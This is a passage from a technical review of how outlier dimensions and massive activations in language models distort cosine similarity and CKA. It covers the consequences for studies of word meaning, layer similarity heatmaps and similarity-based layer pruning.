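Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of random words from different sentences at each layer. This average is the usual measure of anisotropy, and it would be 0 if the hidden states pointed evenly in all directions. In the 12-layer GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in the last layer. It also tended to rise with depth in BERT and in ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer.

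Ethayarajh then compared occurrences of the same word. With $h_1, \dots, h_n$ as the hidden states of word $w$ in $n$ different sentences, the adjusted self-similarity is

$$\text{SelfSim}^*(w) = \underset{j\neq k}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(h_j, h_k)\; -\; \underset{\text{random words } x,\,y}{\text{mean}}\ \cos(h_x, h_y).$$

The similarity between occurrences of the same word, measured against that of random words, fell with depth in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer it was almost zero, so two occurrences of one word were hardly more alike than two random words. Ethayarajh interpreted the decline as upper layers adapting each word to its sentence rather than losing its meaning. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest scores although they have few senses, which suggests that the variety of contexts a word appears in affects its score more than its number of meanings does.

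Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, tested each layer against human ratings of word pairs. They averaged each word's hidden states over many Wikipedia sentences to get a single vector per word, then computed the cosine similarity of the word pairs in four datasets (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500). They scored each layer by the rank correlation between its cosines and the ratings. With 100,000 sentences, the 12-layer BERT scored best in layers 0 (the input embedding) to 3, and its scores dropped sharply in later layers. RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, scored best at layer 0 on all four datasets.

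Bommasani and colleagues found that the early peak arises partly because hidden states in later layers vary more from sentence to sentence, which makes an average over few sentences noisy. For a 24-layer BERT on SimLex-999, the best layer moved from 1 to 6 to 15 as they increased the number of sentences from 100,000 to 500,000 to a million. But they didn't rescale the hidden states, so any outlier dimensions remained.

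### Splitting a cosine into dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, described the final-layer correlations with human judgment in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet as little to none, and asked whether the cosine itself was to blame. A cosine is a sum over dimensions, so each dimension's part in it is easy to compute:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} CC_i(u,v), \qquad CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

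Averaging $CC_i$ over many random pairs gives dimension $i$'s contribution to the mean cosine. All four models have 768 dimensions, so equal contributions would be about 0.13% each.

Timkey and van Schijndel took 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128, and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. They computed the contributions at the input embedding and all 12 layers. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The table shows some of their results, and its last column comes from a further test described below.

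| Model | Layer | Mean cosine | Share of largest dimension | Share of next two | $r^2$ without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3 | 0.589 | 29% | 41% | 0.991 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 21% | 0.819 |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.5% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 28% | 0.566 |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.124 |
| XLNet | 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.5% | 0.028 |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.130 | 3% | 5% | 0.998 |
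| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 11% | 19% | 0.987 |

A single rogue dimension contributes more than 99% of the mean cosine in layer 11 of XLNet. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five dimensions that contributed most, the mean stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model, and the four models' curves became much more alike. Self-similarity was then high at all depths, including the late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where occurrences of the same word had seemed no more alike than random words.

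### One dimension with a value of 180

In the last layer of XLNet, dimension 667 has a mean of 180.0. The other 767 dimensions average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose that dimension 667 were exactly 180 for every token and that the other values were independent noise around zero. For two unrelated tokens the noise terms in the dot product nearly cancel, which leaves

$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{180^2}{180^2 + 767\times 0.77^2} = \frac{32{,}400}{32{,}855} \approx 0.99.$$

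The two tokens have nothing in common in 767 of their 768 dimensions, and their cosine is still almost 1.

The measured mean cosine at this layer is lower, 0.884, because the dimension's value varies between tokens. Moderate variation would not explain the gap, since two tokens with values of only 90 would still have a cosine of 0.95. Some tokens must have values near or below zero. The real distribution is surely more complicated, but if one token in fifteen had a value of 0 and the rest had 193, the mean value would still be 180. In 87% of pairs, both tokens would have the large value and their cosine would be 0.99. In the other 13%, the cosine would be close to 0. The mean cosine would then be 0.86, which matches the contribution that Timkey and van Schijndel measured for the largest dimension (97.3% of 0.884).

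### A shifted average or a changed ranking

A constant outlier raises the average cosine but still lets the other dimensions determine which pairs are most similar. If both tokens have the value $c$ in the outlier dimension, and $u'$ and $v'$ are the rest of their hidden states, then for large $c$

$$\cos(u,v) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert u'-v'\rVert^2}{2c^2}.$$

Every cosine is close to 1, but pairs that are closer together in the other dimensions still have higher cosines. This ranking can differ somewhat from the ranking without the outlier, because it depends on distance rather than angle in those dimensions.

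The outlier also shrinks the differences between pairs. With the outlier fixed at 180, the cosines of unrelated pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.0007, compared with 0.036 without it. Subtracting the average cosine of random words, as Ethayarajh did, removes the shift but not the shrinkage. Suppose two occurrences of a word have a cosine of 0.5 in the other 767 dimensions. Their cosine in the full space is 0.993, and subtracting the baseline of 0.986 leaves an adjusted self-similarity of 0.007. An analyst would conclude that the layer's representations contain almost no information about which word is being processed.

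An outlier that varies between tokens also changes the ranking of pairs by similarity. If the values of dimension 667 ranged from 90 to 180, that dimension alone would make the cosines range from about 0.95 to 0.99. This spread is more than 50 times the standard deviation that the other 767 dimensions produce, so the pairs that look most similar would be those with the largest values in dimension 667. A low mean cosine does not show that a layer is free of outliers, because a dimension can change the ranking without raising the mean. If half the tokens had a value of 180 and half had −180, random pairs would have cosines near 0.99 or −0.99, and the mean would be zero.

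Timkey and van Schijndel tested the ranking by removing the dimension with the largest mean contribution and correlating the new cosines with the old ones over the same pairs. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variance in the original cosines that the remaining dimensions explain. In the last layer of GPT-2, the largest dimension supplies 76% of the mean cosine, but removing it leaves an $r^2$ of 0.819, so that dimension acts mostly as a constant. In layer 11 of BERT, the largest dimension supplies a similar share, 88%, but removing it leaves an $r^2$ of only 0.046. In the last layer of XLNet, $r^2$ is 0.028. Cosine similarity in these last two cases in effect measures one dimension.

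Removing more dimensions also lowers $r^2$ in GPT-2's last layer, to 0.232. The number removed is unclear because the published values for three and five removed dimensions are identical in every transformer, probably through a copying error. The paper's RoBERTa and XLNet values also appear unchanged in a separate table for Euclidean distance, so one of the two tables is probably wrong for those models. The BERT and GPT-2 values differ between the tables. Choosing which dimensions to remove by their mean contribution can also miss a dimension that varies widely around zero.

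### Four corrections compared with human judgments

If outlier dimensions hide word meaning, correcting for them should restore late layers' agreement with human judgments. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the comparison on the same four datasets, which contain 1,894 words and 4,577 word pairs. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they averaged each word's hidden states over many sentences, using 200 to 500 per word. They compared the uncorrected cosines with four corrected versions.

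| Correction | What it does | Effect on agreement with human judgments | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | Subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation | Largest and most consistent improvement | Early layers of BERT |
| Mean subtraction | Subtracts each dimension's mean only | Substantial improvement in most models | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
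| All-but-the-top | Subtracts the mean, then removes the seven directions of greatest variance | Generally effective | Last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Ranks | Replaces each value by its rank within the hidden state | Significant improvement in all layers of all models, but often smaller than with standardisation or all-but-the-top | No layer |

After these corrections, the later layers agreed with human judgments about as well as the intermediate layers, and sometimes better. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that word meaning persists to the end of the network and that the outlier dimensions had hidden it.

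Mean subtraction failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary most. It removes each dimension's constant shift but leaves its variance unchanged, so one to three dimensions with huge variance still determined which word pairs looked similar. Standardisation gives every dimension the same variance, so none of them can dominate.

The failure of all-but-the-top is harder to explain. The method removes principal components, which can combine many dimensions, so removing seven of them may also remove information about meaning. This could explain why, in RoBERTa, removing one component worked better than removing seven. But in GPT-2's last layer, removing components gave no significant improvement, no matter how many were removed.

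This comparison shows that late layers still contain information about a word's meaning, but it doesn't show how prominent that information is for a single token. Averaging a word's vectors over hundreds of sentences can reveal its general meaning even if that meaning makes up only a small part of each hidden state. The averaging cannot explain the improvement, though, because the corrected and uncorrected cosines came from the same sentences.

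Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, used Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. The task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both sentences, and they answered yes whenever the cosine between its two hidden states exceeded a threshold. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero moved the best layer from 7 to 10 in BERT and from 10 to 11 in RoBERTa. The best accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 68.4% in BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% in RoBERTa. These small gains suggest that the outliers affected which layer performed best more than the amount of usable information about word senses.

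Luo and colleagues also found that zeroing the outliers raised adjusted self-similarity, but that it still fell with depth. Ethayarajh's conclusion that later layers adapt words more strongly to their context therefore still holds in BERT and RoBERTa, although the effect is smaller than it appeared in the raw curves.

### Do the same dimensions drive predictions?

A measure dominated by one dimension would be less of a problem if the model's predictions also depended mainly on that dimension. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting dimensions to zero, one at a time, in each of the last four layers. They measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and averaged it over 10,000 predictions. They then compared each dimension's share of the total effect with its share of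 the mean cosine.

A dimension's share of cosine similarity did not match its share of influence on the predictions in any of the models. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel add that zeroing a rogue dimension often changes predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. Their evidence shows that cosine similarity gives these dimensions far too much weight, but not that the model could do without them. Deleting two outlier dimensions from every layer of BERT seriously damages its accuracy, as a later section describes.

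*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) finds outlier dimensions in the last layers of many modern models and traces them to a simple heuristic of predicting frequent words. When the context calls for a rarer word, the other dimensions together can outweigh them. If this explanation is right, outlier dimensions are useful for prediction but unsuitable for comparing word meanings, because they raise the probability of words like "the" and "and" in most contexts, regardless of the current word.

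### Position, punctuation and frequency

Because rogue dimensions dominate cosine similarity, it mostly reflects the information they carry. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of these dimensions and found that they depend strongly on whether a token is a full stop or is at position 0. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two tokens at position 0 had a mean cosine above 0.99. Tokens at other positions still had mean cosines of 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. Leaving out the first token would remove GPT-2's massive activations, which occur only there, but much of the anisotropy would remain.

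Luo and colleagues traced the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to the position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. In BERT, dimension 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of hidden states, and it is also extreme in the embedding for the first position. BERT, unlike a pre-norm model, normalises the residual stream after each block and then applies the same learned gains and biases to every token. According to Luo and colleagues, this step spreads the outlier from the first position to all tokens, and the residual connections carry it to later layers.

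They tested the link by training two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position embeddings and one without. Only the model with position embeddings developed outliers, this time in dimension 81, so the affected dimension depends on the training run. The model without them could not tell word order, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the other model. It might therefore have lacked outliers because it failed to learn much about language, not because the position signal itself was missing.

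Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. In BERT's two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381 in the version they used, the magnitude of a token's value correlates with the token's frequency in the training data. This correlation is strong in the early layers for dimension 308 and highest in the middle layers for dimension 381. It remains when they leave out the special markers at the start and end of each text. A similarity curve over depth may therefore partly reflect word frequency, to a degree that varies by layer.

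To test for causation, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on altered text. They measured an outlier's strength by how much deleting it reduced accuracy on a sentence-reasoning task.

| Training text | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy without its most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Separator marker after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator marker only once per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
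| Marker after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The model trained with fewer frequent tokens had no comparably damaging outlier, which supports the frequency account. However, Puccetti and colleagues concede that it was also a weaker model, which could explain part of the smaller loss. The separator result fits that account less well, because making the marker about ten times rarer left the model with a more damaging outlier. This model had only one outlier, while the model trained with a marker after every sentence had two, and they suggest that it relied more heavily on the one it had.

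Position and frequency are hard to separate in these models. In BERT, the token at position 0 is always the same marker, which makes that marker one of the most frequent tokens. Puccetti and colleagues think both mechanisms may contribute, because one outlier dimension in each model matters most in layers 4 to 6 and the other in layers 10 and 11.

### Evidence from newer models

The human-judgment comparison covers four 12-layer models from 2018 and 2019, and direct replications on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The studies below test its mechanism or apply its lessons, but they don't repeat the comparison layer by layer.

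The closest study is by Parupudi (2026). *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* tested how well 19 similarity measures matched human labels for pairs of sentences, using 19 text encoders, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In nine encoders, a single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. On these, a rank-based measure beat cosine similarity by an average of 0.053 in rank correlation with the labels. On the other ten, the best alternative to cosine similarity gained only 0.001.

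Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance. In the nine affected encoders, the average correlation for cosine similarity rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the best alternative measure shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. The same correction slightly lowered the scores of the evenly spread encoders, presumably because their main directions carry meaning. In GPT-2, removing the ten directions nearly eliminated the advantage of other measures, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel could not repair GPT-2's last layer in this way. Parupudi's test compares sentences, while theirs compares words averaged over many contexts.

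Parupudi's data also support the distinction between constant and variable outliers. The share of variance in the largest dimension had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the gain from using other measures, compared with 0.69 for the mean cosine of random pairs. Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the first correlation falls to 0.91. The variance share's advantage over the mean cosine is also smaller with rank correlation.

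Some recent studies check for anisotropy before they interpret cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) treats raw cosine similarity as unreliable and measures the mean cosine of 10,000 random pairs at each layer. It also divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives a value near 1 if the vectors share a direction. Both checks can reveal an outlier dimension with a constant value, but neither would detect one that varies widely around zero.

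*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in Google's Gemma-3 1B. It compared how twelve models' hidden states arrange emotions, using a table of pairwise cosines for each model. The table for the base version of Gemma correlated with those of the other eleven models at only 0.17 to 0.25. The study attributes this to high anisotropy, which makes the differences between cosines so small that rounding and other noise can obscure them. This is plausible because unrelated pairs in the XLNet example differ by about 0.0007, while bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, has steps of about 0.004 just below 1. However, a model that did arrange emotions differently would also show weak correlations. Recomputing the table from standardised hidden states would help to distinguish the two cases.

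Rogue dimensions also occur in speech models. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports a mean cosine of 0.46 between random vectors from wav2vec2 and finds dimensions with unusually large means, especially in layers 22 and 23. Puccetti and colleagues had found no outliers in a model of the same family, but they counted a dimension as an outlier only if deleting it clearly reduced accuracy. A dimension can dominate cosine similarity without meeting that condition, as happens in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

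## Layers that look nearly identical

Analysts also compare whole layers. If two layers hold almost the same representation, the layers between them seem to do little, and an engineer may try to delete them to make the model faster. Two common measures are centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of examples, and the cosine between a token's hidden states at two depths, which shows how far its direction has turned. Outliers can push both measures towards 1. CKA is distorted by a few tokens with huge activations, and the cosine by a dimension with huge values across tokens.

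### How linear CKA compares two layers

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers for the same $m$ examples, with one row per example. The Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the dot product of every pair of examples. Multiplying each on both sides by $C = I - \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the row and column means and gives $K'$ and $L'$. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices, with each written out as one long vector:

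$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle K', L'\rangle}{\lVert K'\rVert\,\lVert L'\rVert}.$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a layer's dimensions or multiplying all its values by a constant does not change the score, and the two layers can have different widths because both Gram matrices are $m \times m$.

An equivalent formula shows what drives the score. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th principal component of the centred $X$, a unit vector with one entry per example, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance it explains. Then

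$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

The formula weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so large components count far more than small ones. If the first component explains nearly all the variance in both layers, the formula reduces to $\langle u_X^1, u_Y^1\rangle^2$. CKA then depends only on how closely that component matches between the two layers.

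### Blocks in image networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed CKA between all pairs of layers in ResNets. These are image-recognition networks whose layers, like those of transformers, add their output to a running stream. Heatmaps of the scores for the wider and deeper networks contained a large bright square, which marked a long run of layers that all looked nearly the same. The researchers named this pattern the block structure. It appeared in every training run, although its size and position varied. Smaller networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

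Inside the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance and stayed almost constant from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed that component from the representations, the block nearly disappeared.

In a follow-up study, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) projected every test image onto this component and traced it to a few images whose projections were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In the layers of the block, the activations for these images had very large norms and pointed in similar directions. The images also shared a simple visual feature, which was a blue background in one training run of ResNet-164 and a white background in another. Plain images in the matching colour produced even larger activations.

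Nguyen and colleagues then recomputed the heatmaps without the images that had the largest projections. Removing the top 10% eliminated the block in all three training runs of ResNet-164, and in one run removing 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so the block had reflected a minority of the images. Two other versions of CKA, which compare examples differently, showed weaker blocks, and these also disappeared without the dominant images.

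Although a few images produced the high scores in the heatmap, the network could partly do without some layers in the block. In the 2020 study, Nguyen and colleagues deleted parts of the networks one after another, and accuracy stayed almost level while they were deleting inside the block structure.

### How one token can make two layers match

In a transformer the examples are often tokens, and the first token can play the part of the dominant images. Suppose its row has norm $M$ in one layer and $M'$ in another, far above the norms of all other tokens. Nearly everything in the first Gram matrix is then the single entry $M^2$, and centring gives

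$$K' \approx M^2\, h h^\top, \qquad L' \approx M'^2\, h h^\top,$$

where $h$ has the entry $1 - \tfrac1m$ for the first token and $-\tfrac1m$ for every other token. The two matrices differ only by a constant factor, so CKA is close to 1. The direction of the first token's hidden state has dropped out entirely. The layers could have their massive activations in different dimensions and would still match, because the score registers only that the same token is the outlier in both.

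When spikes are of realistic size, the other tokens have almost no influence on CKA. If one token has a norm of 3,000, roughly the figure for LLaMA2-7B, and 99 others have a norm of 10, the CKA of two plateau layers is at least 0.99, however much the 99 tokens differ between the layers.

The next example is invented so that the exact scores are easy to compute. It has 100 ordinary tokens of norm 1. In layer A, half of them have the value 1 in one dimension and the other half have −1. Layer B also has 50 of each, but a token's sign in A does not predict its sign in B. We then add one or two dominant tokens in dimensions of their own. The last column gives the score from the unbiased estimator, described below.

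| Dominant tokens | Ordinary tokens in the two layers | Ordinary CKA | Unbiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unrelated | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| One, norm 10 in both layers | Unrelated | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| One, norm 100 in both layers | Unrelated | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Two at right angles, norm 100 in both layers | Unrelated | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Two in the same direction, norm 100 in both layers | Unrelated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
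| One, norm 100 in layer A and 1 in layer B | Identical | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the opposite error. A token that spikes in only one of the layers makes them look unrelated, although the other 100 tokens are unchanged. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that moving a single example in one of two identical representations can reduce their CKA to almost zero. Massive activations can therefore produce a sharp-edged block of matching layers. All layers on the plateau match one another, and none of them matches the layers before the spike appears or after a late transformer block cancels it.

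### What the unbiased estimator changes

The ordinary CKA score includes the diagonal entries of the Gram matrices, which compare each example with itself. These entries are never negative, so even unrelated layers get a positive score. For two independent matrices of Gaussian noise, each with $m$ tokens and $p$ dimensions, CKA is about $p/(p+m)$, which is 0.98 for 100 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses how CKA tends towards 1 when dimensions far outnumber examples. The bias is smaller for real hidden states, which vary in far fewer directions than noise, but it is a reason to distrust high scores from short texts.

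The numerator and both terms in the denominator of CKA are estimates of a quantity called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The ordinary estimate is $\langle K', L'\rangle/(m-1)^2$. The unbiased one first sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero, giving $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and then computes

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1 = \frac{1}{m(m-3)}\left(\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde L\mathbf{1}}{(m-1)(m-2)} - \frac{2}{m-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right).$$

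CKA based on this estimate can be negative, with a range from −1 to 1.

The square of a dominant token's norm lies on the diagonal, so the unbiased estimator discards it. If the token's hidden state is at right angles to all the others, its influence disappears, as the third and fourth rows of the table show. But when two dominant tokens point the same way, their dot product is also about $M^2$ and lies off the diagonal, so the estimator keeps it. The unbiased score then goes to 1, as the ordinary one does. Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased estimator in both ResNet studies and still found blocks, because their dominant images were numerous and aligned.

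Language models often resemble the aligned case. On the plateau, the first tokens of different texts have nearly the same hidden state, so stacking the tokens of 50 texts produces at least 50 aligned spikes, and delimiters can add more. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that sink tokens in the middle of a sequence had the same massive dimensions as the BOS token and pointed in nearly the same direction. Rotating them away from the BOS token's direction removed both the sinks and the massive activations.

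A single spiked token can also distort the unbiased score, because ordinary tokens are not exactly at right angles to it. Centring would cancel the ordinary tokens' values in the spike dimension if they were all equal. If they instead vary by about 0.5 from token to token, a spike of 3,000 multiplies that variation into off-diagonal differences of about 1,500, while the dot product of two ordinary tokens of norm 10 cannot exceed 100. The estimator would mostly compare the ordinary tokens' values in that one dimension. Leaving out the spiked tokens avoids the problem under either estimator.

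*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input included the BOS token. A block of nearly identical layers in a CKA heatmap of these models could therefore disappear when the BOS token is removed.

### CKA heatmaps of language models

Studies that repeat the removal test on a transformer are hard to find. Most recent work computes CKA on all tokens, or on averages over them, and interprets the blocks as redundancy or as stages of processing.

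In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) plotted heatmaps of ordinary CKA for LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The middle layers formed blocks of high similarity, while the first two layers and the last one stood apart. They concluded that the middle layers are highly redundant and built a compression method that merges them. This middle region starts and ends at nearly the same layers as the spike, which lasts from layer 2 to layer 31 in LLaMA2-7B and ends in the last layer of LLaMA3-8B. But the first and last layers also do different work from the rest, processing the input words and preparing the prediction, so the overlap doesn't establish that the spike causes the high similarity. Recomputing the heatmaps without the first token and the affected delimiters would show whether it does.

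The compression results suggest some redundancy, but less than we would expect if the layers were nearly identical. Merging layers to remove 20% of LLaMA2-7B lowered its average score on seven tasks from 66.8 to 61.9, and removing 35% lowered it to 51.9.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) turns the CKA heatmap into a curve by measuring the distance between the rows of each pair of neighbouring layers. It interprets large peaks in the curve as boundaries between "compartments". A spike alone could produce such peaks. In a 32-layer model whose ordinary tokens never changed, the scores from the last row of the table above would give a peak of about 5.5 where the spike appears, another where it vanishes, and almost nothing elsewhere.

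Choosing where to measure can reduce this risk. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) applies ordinary CKA at eleven sites in every layer, including the normalised inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks. RMSNorm gives the rows of these inputs roughly equal lengths, so a spiked token cannot dominate the Gram matrix through its norm. It can still do so at the feed-forward outputs, another of the eleven sites, in the layers that write or cancel the spike.

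*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) is the widest survey, with ordinary CKA computed for 13 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Usama and Jung first averaged the tokens of each text, which changes the effect of the spike, as a later section describes. In every model, many pairs of distant layers had a CKA of at least 0.8. Usama and Jung emphasise that such pairs outnumber similar neighbouring pairs by 3.6 to 15.9 times, but this ratio depends heavily on the number of layers. A model with $n$ layers has $n-1$ neighbouring pairs and $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ non-neighbouring pairs, so if all layers were identical the ratio would be $(n-2)/2$. For the 36-layer SmolLM3-3B that is 17, close to the 15.9 they found. The share of similar pairs is more informative. It is 94% in SmolLM3-3B, 82% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 40% in Qwen2.5-7B.

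In Qwen2.5-7B, the first three layers resembled the last ones more than the middle ones. Usama and Jung attribute this to growing variance in the residual stream, which they think pushes early and late layers into similar regions. The model starts writing its massive activations in the fourth layer and cancels them in the last two. These activations could therefore explain why the middle layers differ from those at both ends, but they could not on their own make the two ends alike. Usama and Jung included the first token in their heatmaps, so the heatmaps cannot be used to separate these explanations.

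Usama and Jung came closest to the question in Mistral-7B, where 5% of token positions accounted for 68.4% of the variance across positions, compared with 14–16% in models with standard attention. They attributed this to Mistral's sliding attention window. Massive activations at a few tokens would also concentrate the variance, but we would then expect high figures for the LLaMA models too. Their pruning method did better on Mistral when they switched from averaged to full token data. However, they also replaced cosine similarity with CKA in the same step, so the token data alone may not explain the improvement.

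*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares different language models and reports consistent trends across ordinary and unbiased CKA. This agreement does not rule out the influence of sink tokens, because aligned spikes raise both scores.

### One channel in LLaDA-8B

A dimension with the same large value at every token hardly affects CKA, because centring subtracts what all examples share. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) shows an extreme case in RoBERTa, where it compares layers by the hidden state of the start-of-text token. This vector is identical for all texts at the input to the first layer, so centring leaves nothing and CKA is zero. Per-token cosine similarity does not use centring, so a large constant dimension can raise it almost to 1.

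Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found such a dimension in LLaDA-8B. This model generates text by diffusion, starting from a masked text and filling in the gaps over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its architecture is otherwise almost the same as that of Llama-3.1-8B, so the two are easy to compare. Dimension 3848 is very large at all tokens through the first half of LLaDA's layers, up to five times as large as the next outlier.

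Conzelmann and colleagues measured the similarity of layers $i$ and $j$ as the cosine between a token's hidden states at the two depths, averaged over all tokens of 128 texts with 2,048 tokens each. In LLaDA, almost all layers were extremely similar, and early layers were nearly identical even with 15 or more layers between them. They then set dimension 3848 to zero in the calculation, without changing the model. The similarities fell somewhat, but LLaDA's layers still looked more alike than Llama's. In Llama-3.1-8B, early layers were distinct and later ones more alike, and removing the largest outlier from the calculation barely changed the similarities. They present these results as heatmaps and give no numerical values for the 8B models.

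The arithmetic is the same as for dimension 667 of XLNet in the previous section. If dimension 3848 had the same value in two layers, and that value were three times the length of the rest of the hidden state, the layers would score 0.95 even with a cosine of only 0.5 across all other dimensions. They would score 0.90 if those other dimensions were unrelated, with a cosine of 0.

The effect in Llama is probably small because its massive activations affect only a few tokens, each with a weight of 1/2,048 in the average. Llama's largest dimension also changes from layer to layer, so no single dimension can make many layers look similar.

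Conzelmann and colleagues next tested whether LLaDA's early layers were redundant in practice. They kept every layer but set individual weights to zero, half of them on average. One version removed more weights from early layers, from 58% in the first down to 42% in the last, and the other did the reverse. LLaDA did 8.4% better when the early layers lost more weights, while Llama did 8.4% worse. Rounding the weights to three bits also hurt LLaDA less, reducing its accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 1.8%, compared with 64.7% for Llama.

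These early layers were therefore easier to compress, even though one dimension had inflated their similarity. This was partly because the pruning method keeps weights with large inputs, which protects the outlier. At the highest sparsity, 70%, LLaDA did better on question answering when the deeper layers were pruned more. Conzelmann and colleagues suspect that the method had by then begun to cut weights connected to dimension 3848. Deleting that dimension reduced LLaDA's accuracy on the maths problems from 83% to zero.

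Two much smaller models support the view that the redundancy does not depend on the outlier. Conzelmann and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 160 million parameters, on the same text. The diffusion model developed no comparable outlier, but the average similarity was still 0.877 among its first four layers, against 0.787 among its last four. For the left-to-right model, the figures were 0.818 and 0.829. Each average covers 16 pairs, which must include each layer paired with itself. Without those four perfect scores, the figures would be about 0.84 and 0.72 for the diffusion model and 0.76 and 0.77 for the left-to-right model, so the contrast between the models remains.

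The finding about dimension 3848 comes from only one model. DREAM-7B, another diffusion model, was initialized from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and the two models have almost identical similarity patterns.

### What this means for pruning by similarity

Engineers who shorten language models often choose layers by the same cosine. Men and colleagues introduced the best-known score, Block Influence, in a method called ShortGPT:

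$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \underset{\text{tokens } t}{\text{mean}}\ \cos\!\big(h_{\ell,t},\, h_{\ell+1,t}\big),$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ before layer $\ell$. ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores. Some papers leave out the "1 −", so that a high score marks a redundant layer. A variant for runs of several layers compares the hidden states before and after the whole run, and angular distance converts the cosine $c$ of such a comparison into $\arccos(c)/\pi$.

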